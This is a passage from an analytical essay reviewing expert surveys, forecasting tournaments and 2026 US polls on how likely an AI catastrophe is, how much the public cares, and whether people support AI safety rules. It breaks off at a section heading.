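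The AI Impacts survey comes close to showing this directly. Its respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, also rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Substantial or extreme concern was warranted for the spread of false information according to 86% of them, for manipulation of public opinion according to 79%, for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses according to 73%, and for worsening inequality according to 71%. They thus put much the same problems at the top as the UCL respondents did, which is unsurprising, since misinformation is already happening and the median respondent thought extinction unlikely.

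When AI Impacts described the alignment problem to survey respondents, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But respondents didn't generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on something else.

Researchers' main worries may affect the pressure on labs more than their probability estimates do. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but worries most about misinformation will probably never press a lab about loss of control, but might press it quite hard about misuse, which would require some of the same safeguards.

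### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and a sample of the public.

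Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

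| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when the question specified no scenario. Both figures are closer to the slow-progress answers, which suggests that the typical expert thought rapid progress by 2030 was unlikely.

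That expectation may not last. In the previous wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR estimated that an Anthropic model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd later compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less.

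If rapid progress is more likely than the panel assumed, the panel's figures imply a higher overall risk. Using its estimates of a 10% risk with rapid progress and 2% without it, the overall risk by 2100 would be 3.6% if the rapid scenario is 20% likely, and 6.8% if it is 60% likely. This calculation ignores scenarios in between. However, the rapid scenario requires AI to master physical work, and progress in mathematics and software is weak evidence about whether it will.

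Forecasters who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe also disagreed about how people would respond to smaller disasters. Some expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates assume that governments will respond this way, so a government that relaxed because of these estimates would make them less reliable.

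Forecasters do expect warning events. The institute also asked how likely it is that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Panelists most often thought of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

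Few of these people think AI is bad on balance. In the earlier wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Superforecasters were more confident than the experts both that AI would do good and that it would cause a large accident.

### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022, the institute tested whether people who disagree about such risks could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued, and the institute paid those who persuaded others.

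The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

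In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest why participants did not move closer to agreement after exchanging evidence for months, as perfectly rational people should have. Ordinary people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they can do so more freely when no result can prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

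In comments under the announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing hastily written notes, slow replies and no chance to talk things through. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems could explain some of the stubbornness even if neither side was biased.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller project that deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

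By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than AI experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

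This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because predicting next year's test scores well isn't evidence of a special ability to predict whether AI will kill everyone. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were less accurate than a simple formula that extends the current trend. Most importantly, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw.

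The AI results weaken the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% because it depended partly on a belief about timing that superforecasters no longer hold. In 2022 the superforecasters said that their estimate of extinction from AI would more than quadruple, to over 1.5%, if artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. In a follow-up survey, they gave such general intelligence only a 13% chance of arriving by then. Superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists, and their median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2047. The definitions differ, but superforecasters clearly now expect powerful AI much sooner.

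### People who work on AI safety

The highest estimates come from specialists in AI risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers on AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a private summit. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question covered all causes, including nuclear war. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer from AI authors in 2023.

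A summit on existential security attracts people who have already decided to devote their careers to the subject, as the organizers acknowledged. Their estimates still have some value because they have spent longer on the arguments than almost anyone else, but a survey like this can't separate what they learned from what they believed at the start. Several also said they were mostly thinking of disempowerment, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

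| Group and year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
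| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Estimates from users of the public forecasting site Metaculus fall toward the lower end of this range. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points.

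### Do the questions inflate the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". On this view, asking for the probability of extinction suggests to people that extinction is a serious possibility.

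Grace replies that AI Impacts asks about the danger in several ways and gets similar answers. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This reply is only partly successful, because all four versions of the question mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so any effect of those features would appear in every version. The agreement between versions does show that smaller changes in wording, such as a 100-year limit, make little difference.

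The wording of a question can greatly change forecasts about AI. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are almost 70 years apart.

The tournament's organizers also asked college graduates how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If AI researchers respond in the same way, their 5% estimate could fall to almost zero.

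Grace doubts that they do, for two reasons. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. Also, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave about the same numbers as those who hadn't, or slightly higher ones, whereas one would expect serious thought to expose people to other unlikely events and lower their estimates. Both points are reasonable, though the second assumes that people who think about AI risk compare it with unlikely events such as being struck by lightning. A better test would be to show a random half of AI researchers the same examples and ask them for odds, and to ask the other half for percentages.

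Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes a more basic complaint that rewording the question can't resolve, asking sarcastically why someone who finds the question too tangled shouldn't "just make up a number". Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that governments can't avoid guessing, since a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on a guess about the harm. She adds that people used to claim that nobody who works on AI was worried about existential risk, which even very rough answers are enough to refute.

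Critics also suspect that AI Impacts, which has links to the AI safety community, might shape its results to please funders who are worried about AI. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. An organization's account of its own motives is weak evidence. But AI Impacts also registered its analysis in advance and published its questions, which matters more because critics can check for selective reporting or slanted wording themselves.

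### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones, the results overstate how worried the profession is. The size of this bias is easy to calculate for any assumed difference in reply rates between the two groups.

Suppose that a share *p* of all the researchers would give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that these worried researchers are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of the replies, *s*, is then

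s = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Solving for the true share gives

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

Around 40% of the researchers who replied put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If these worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 3 × 0.60), or about 18%. With an overall response rate of 15%, this would mean that about 33% of the worried researchers replied and 11% of the others. A bias this large would cut the share by more than half, but nearly one researcher in five would still put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

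No amount of bias could make the worried group disappear. If 40% of the 15% who replied were worried, they made up 6% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. The true share would be 6% even if every single person who didn't reply was unworried. (If all of those people were worried, it would be 91%.)

The median is more sensitive to response bias. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If they were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers, fewer than half of all researchers would give 5% or more, so the true median would be below 5%. A bias of that size is much more plausible than a threefold one.

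Grace has several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have come from the AI safety community. Women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. But researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

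Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear. Some may still have felt a vague dread, so this check doesn't exclude every bias, but it makes it hard to attribute the 5% to a few committed worriers.

Some skeptics, like Dietterich, deliberately don't respond. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that such opinions might explain 10% of non-responses. If all of these skeptics would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

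The UCL survey is more exposed to the same problem. Grace, whose own survey competes with it, notes that only 4% of the researchers contacted responded and that the UCL team appears to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. We can't tell from a low response rate which way the results might be biased. Researchers who felt strongly about social harms or were tired of talk about extinction might have been the keenest to reply.

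### What "experts doubt the danger" can mean

The phrase is true if it means that most experts don't expect a catastrophe. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 90% chance that AI will not kill a tenth of humanity this century. Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, and in 2023, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely.

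A typical expert doesn't regard the danger as negligible. A 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment isn't low in the sense that a 5% chance of rain is. Skeptics can fairly reply that the 5% figure is uncertain, and that the true median for AI researchers in 2023 may have been 2% or 3%. But these surveys don't show that researchers in general share LeCun's view that the chance is near zero. Most superforecasters in 2022 did put it below 1%, though they expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has.

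Experts and superforecasters both think that a smaller-scale AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is more likely than not by 2050. They are considerably more confident of this than the public is.

The first premise is therefore best supported as a claim about researchers' priorities. Most AI researchers are more concerned with other things than extinction, which could well weaken the pressure they put on labs to prevent it. But in the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, including many who must have thought a catastrophe quite unlikely.

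## What the public believes about AI danger and how much it matters to them

Many members of the public, like many researchers, think an AI catastrophe is possible but worry more about other things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when the Pew Research Center asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, fewer than 4% named AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

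These results measure different attitudes, so they are compatible. But the premise that the public doubts the danger looks false judging by the first result and fairly plausible judging by the second.

### Concern, probability and salience

Polls on AI danger can measure at least three things. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks. Expected probability is how likely they think the harm is. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when nobody has raised it, for example when they vote.

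A parent might think there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone. If a pollster asks how concerned she is, she says "very", because a 2% chance of losing her children is horrifying. Then she goes back to worrying about Friday's rent, which she can do something about. She is one of the 73%, but a pollster who asked how likely the danger is would count her as a skeptic, and AI wouldn't change her vote.

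*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what people think, feel and do. It draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, and the vast majority of the public opinion questions were about what people think. There is much less evidence about what people feel or would do.

The research organization Rethink Priorities tried to separate these attitudes in April 2023. The polling company YouGov had recently asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% had said very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could have taken this to mean how likely the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they actually felt. It therefore asked 2,444 adults separate questions:

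- **Worry in daily life.** 72% worried little or not at all about any negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.
- **Probability.** 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.
- **Ranking.** Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, which put it last among the five causes named. Nuclear war came first with 42%.

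The low figure for daily worry is hard to interpret because Rethink Priorities didn't ask how much people worried about anything else. Perhaps most people don't worry much day to day about any public issue. The answers are also more than three years old, and concern about extinction has probably risen a lot since then.

### Concern when a pollster asks

In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned about the threat to human survival and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents had to choose, so the 33% leaves out anyone who fears both but worries more about humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

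The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The figures below are from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
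| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Warnings about extinction became mainstream news in 2023, but many people also first knowingly used AI tools around then, so the series can't show which of the two made them more concerned. Concern then barely changed for three years while AI became far more capable. The question is also about daily life, so a teacher tired of marking chatbot-written essays would count as "more concerned than excited" even if she had never thought about extinction.

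According to Semafor, polling by Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly 40% of Americans in 2026 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved for two years before that.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys of Americans, including those by Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Strong feelings were especially one-sided. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. How many Americans fear a catastrophe from AI is a separate question.

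### How likely people think a catastrophe is

A Politico poll in September 2026 asked more than 2,000 American adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds thought it was at least "moderate", according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That included 17% who were almost certain. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. (The headline goes beyond the poll, which asked about likelihood and not about terror.)

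The 22% is close to the 25% in the Quinnipiac poll who were not concerned. On either measure, about a quarter of Americans dismiss the danger. If the first premise means that most of the public thinks AI is safe, it is false, at least for the United States in late 2026.

Belief in the danger seems to have risen since 2023, but it is hard to tell by how much. Politico's two thirds is about one and a half times the 44% in YouGov's 2023 poll who thought extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely, though respondents may not take "somewhat likely" and "a moderate chance" to mean the same thing. Politico's figure is about three times the 22% in the Rethink Priorities poll, but that poll is a weaker match because it asked about the next 50 years. YouGov set no time limit, and Landymore mentions none in the Politico question.

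A "moderate" chance could be 5% or 50%. There is some reason to think many people meant a fairly low number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey a few months earlier, the public put the chance of a far smaller AI disaster by 2050 at 35%, well below the experts' figure. AI can't destroy humanity by 2050 without also causing the smaller disaster, so people who gave that a 35% chance should give the destruction of humanity a lower one. The two polls are consistent if "moderate" often meant something like 10%, if people were thinking of dates after 2050, or if the September news changed their minds.

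People may also misreport what they believe, for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. Rethink Priorities checked for this by asking respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been hiding their own belief, or people may be bad at guessing what others think.

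### How the question changes the answer

Poll results differ greatly depending on whether people are offered a middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Gallup asked about harm and good in May but allowed a neutral answer, and only 9% took the positive side and nearly 40% the negative one. The questions differed in other ways too, but it seems that many people who choose "more good" when they have to pick a side don't feel strongly about it.

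How a poll describes AI also affects its results. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options between good and harm, so people who leaned only slightly toward one side didn't have to choose the middle.

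*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, explains that two polls from 2025 seemed to contradict each other because they measured different things. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked whether they felt concerned or excited, and five times as many said concerned as excited. Someone who likes their phone's navigation app but dreads AI's effect on the job market could honestly give a positive answer to Ipsos and a negative one to Pew.

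The gap between the parties depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. When the *Economist* and YouGov asked in September how serious the risks of AI were, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans said "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap in the Politico poll was between those two, with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

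How pollsters find their respondents can matter more than any of this. Roser left out polls based on panels that anyone can join. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%. Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online pool that people sign up for. It adjusted the results to match the population, but that can't fully correct for the kind of person who joins.

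The polls by Quinnipiac, CBS and Politico all appeared in the weeks around the Anthropic researcher's viral resignation, when AI danger was unusually prominent in the news. YouGov's poll from the same period showed concern rising quickly. But when Quinnipiac asked again about AI's effect on day-to-day life, 53% expected more harm than good, almost the same as in March. The news may have made people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their view of AI in ordinary life. Nobody can yet tell whether the fear will last, though the 2023 jump in Pew's series, which also began with a burst of news, did last.

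### What voters put first

Salience is harder to measure than concern because a pollster who asks about AI has already brought it to mind. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. In Pew's July survey, 29% of registered voters named the economy as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, followed by government ethics and reform at 9% and immigration at 7%. The economy also came first in other polls with open-ended questions. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) found that in May, 33% of voters called the economy the most important issue and 24% named Iran, war or foreign policy. Ipsos' *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 54% of registered voters mentioned the economy and high prices when asked to describe what was influencing their vote.

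Many more people pick AI as an important issue when a survey includes it in a list of options. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

| Poll, 2026 | Question | A leading issue | AI |
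|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | The one issue voters want candidates to discuss, in their own words | Economy, 29% | Under 4% |
| AP-NORC, October | Issues among the most important for one's vote, from a list | Economy, 85% | 35% |
| Gallup, October | Issues extremely important for one's vote | Iran, 47% | Data-center construction, 30% |

AI became more prominent in the news between July and October, which may explain part of the difference between Pew's result and AP-NORC's, but the question format probably explains more. The five AP-NORC figures that EconoTimes gives add up to 337%, so respondents on average counted at least three issues among the most important. Someone could include AI among them and still consider it only the fourth or fifth most important.

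Politicians respond to how much they think voters care about an issue, and for AI that may be even less than voters actually care. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93% listed inflation and the cost of living, and 6% listed AI or data centers. Democratic and Republican staff gave nearly the same answer.

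Even someone who cares a great deal about AI may be unable to vote on it. Suppose that a voter gives each issue *i* a weight *wᵢ* and scores two candidates' positions on it as *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*. The voter prefers the first candidate if

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 0.

If the candidates have the same position on AI, or none, then *a* − *b* is zero for that issue and its weight makes no difference. American voters seem to be close to this situation. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share of the survey's 12 policy areas. The budget deficit was second, at 33%. Votes may therefore be a poor guide to how much people care about AI, and the issue could matter much more in elections if one party took a clear position that the other rejected.

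People's use of AI is also weak evidence of how much the danger worries them. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Americans use AI more than ever while viewing it more negatively. Even someone terrified of AI has little reason to give up a chatbot, because they would lose something useful and reduce the risk of extinction by practically nothing. Continued use does mean that customers are putting little pressure on the labs, even if they tell pollsters they are worried.

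### Jobs, data centers and extinction

The 35% who told AP-NORC that AI was among their most important issues may have been thinking of very different things, such as jobs, power bills, children's use of chatbots or the end of the world. Polls about particular harms suggest that the most widespread and pressing worries tend to be about everyday life.

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, nearly 80% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6% thought it would increase it. But many seem to expect the job losses to fall on other people. American workers are less likely than workers worldwide to think AI will replace them personally, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. A threat to the job market is easier to ignore than a threat to one's own job, which may help explain why such a common belief has so little influence on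 votes.

Opposition to data centers is more intense. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), conducted at the end of October, 52% of likely voters thought new data centers were bad for the country, including 32% who thought they were very bad, while 26% thought they were good. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building an AI data center in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro, an associate professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac quoted in EconoTimes, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Local councils can also refuse data centers, whereas people who fear extinction from AI have no obvious official to complain to.

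Worry about AI's effect on the environment and schools is growing. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, about a month after the extinction debate reached a mass audience. The sharp increases that Park highlights in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (2026) were in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and school education, and young adults drove them.

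Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that people who expected AI to do more harm than good overall were much more likely to worry about it in daily life. Believing that AI might cause extinction was more weakly related to worry. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find job losses easier to imagine than extinction, and may feel more able to do something about them.

Labs could address only some of the public's everyday worries about AI by testing their models for longer. Someone who campaigns against a data center because of its electricity use would have the same objection even if its models were perfectly safe.

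### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, they were the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than most. In a Gallup poll, people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Dreksler and colleagues, reviewing earlier surveys, note that people in China and India were often more optimistic than Americans and Britons.

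These surveys asked about AI in general, not about catastrophe. People can be enthusiastic about AI products and still fear losing control of AI, so the surveys can't show that people elsewhere doubt the danger. They do suggest that pressure from general dislike of AI will be weaker in much of the world.

Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in rich countries where many use AI every day tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". This pattern holds between countries, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it, and within a country the heaviest users might well be the least afraid. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can be more concerned about certain risks. Ipsos attributes American pessimism to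 distrust of institutions and a widespread belief that the economy is rigged for the rich. This is plausible and would explain why rich countries differ from one another, but Ipsos didn't test it.

American and Chinese companies train almost all of the world's most-used AI models, according to Our World in Data. Americans, who are pessimistic about AI, are therefore better placed to press the leading American labs than the more optimistic publics of countries that only use the labs' products.

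### Doubt about danger and doubt about ability

People might doubt that AI is dangerous because they doubt it will become very capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave estimates that depended heavily on how fast AI improves, and the public's estimates may too.

*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, found that the company's staff had much higher expectations of AI's future abilities than the American public. In polls taken in August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve, so showing the public today's models may do little to close the gap. Anthropic's employees know more than most people about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an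 AI company and have a financial interest in its success.

Low expectations don't seem to prevent concern, though. If 39% of Americans expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 73% are concerned about human survival, at least 34% are concerned without expecting the discovery by that date. This assumes that the two polls represent the same population and that opinions didn't change much between August and September. People in this group may expect AI to reach that level later, or they may think it could be dangerous without reaching it.

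People who expect a lot from AI don't necessarily fear it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* compares surveys in which AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's effects over the next 20 years. Among experts, 73% expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs and 84% expected one on medical care, compared with 23% and 44% of the public. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may see more reason to build it quickly, even if they also see more danger.

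The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll offers mixed evidence on whether doubt about AI's ability and doubt about its danger go together. Older people were more skeptical that AI would become more intelligent than humans and less likely to think it might cause extinction. But across all respondents, worry was less closely related to believing that AI would surpass human intelligence than to expecting extinction or general harm. Two thirds of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about it little or not at all.

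Doubt about AI's abilities may affect how much weight voters give to AI danger more than it affects whether they are concerned about it. A voter who expects very powerful AI only in 2060 can be concerned about it and still reasonably vote on the price of groceries this year. If so, visible progress in AI could make the danger matter more to voters without making many more of them believe in it. Testing this would require asking the same people, before and after a major advance, when they expect powerful AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is and which issues will decide their vote.

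## Do people who doubt the danger want weaker safety rules?

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, while 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Only 9% opposed this. Some people who doubt the danger must therefore want rules, so the second premise is false if it means that doubters in general oppose them. But doubters might still want rules less often than worried people do, or want less strict ones.

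### What Americans ask for

Other polls from 2026 had similar results. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found in October that most adults thought AI was developing too quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in the spring. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) include questions about particular rules. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its questions need closer scrutiny.

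| Poll, 2026 | What people favored | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March to April | More regulation of AI | 75% | 4% wanted less |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety standards over no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Verasight, June | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% | 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | Government has regulated AI too little | 68% | 8% said too much |
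| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 8% said too slow |

People agree less on how far to restrict AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four answers about the pace of development, 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 43% had that concern but didn't choose a stop.

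Some of the support is probably shallow. Verasight gave respondents two ways to say yes, two ways to say no and no middle option. When it asked whom they trusted more to judge whether an AI model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many of the 89% may have agreed to something that sounded sensible but that they had never thought about.

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, presenting each policy with the strongest objection to it to discourage easy agreement. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The temporary ban also beat no regulation, by 63% to 17%. Many voters apparently want someone to control AI development and are flexible about how.

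The wording favored the standards option, which promised guardrails against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Support for federal oversight varied with the wording, from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The institute also used panels that anyone can join. But Annenberg, which recruits its panel by random sampling and doesn't describe any dangers in its question, found that 68% wanted more regulation.

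### How many doubters want rules anyway

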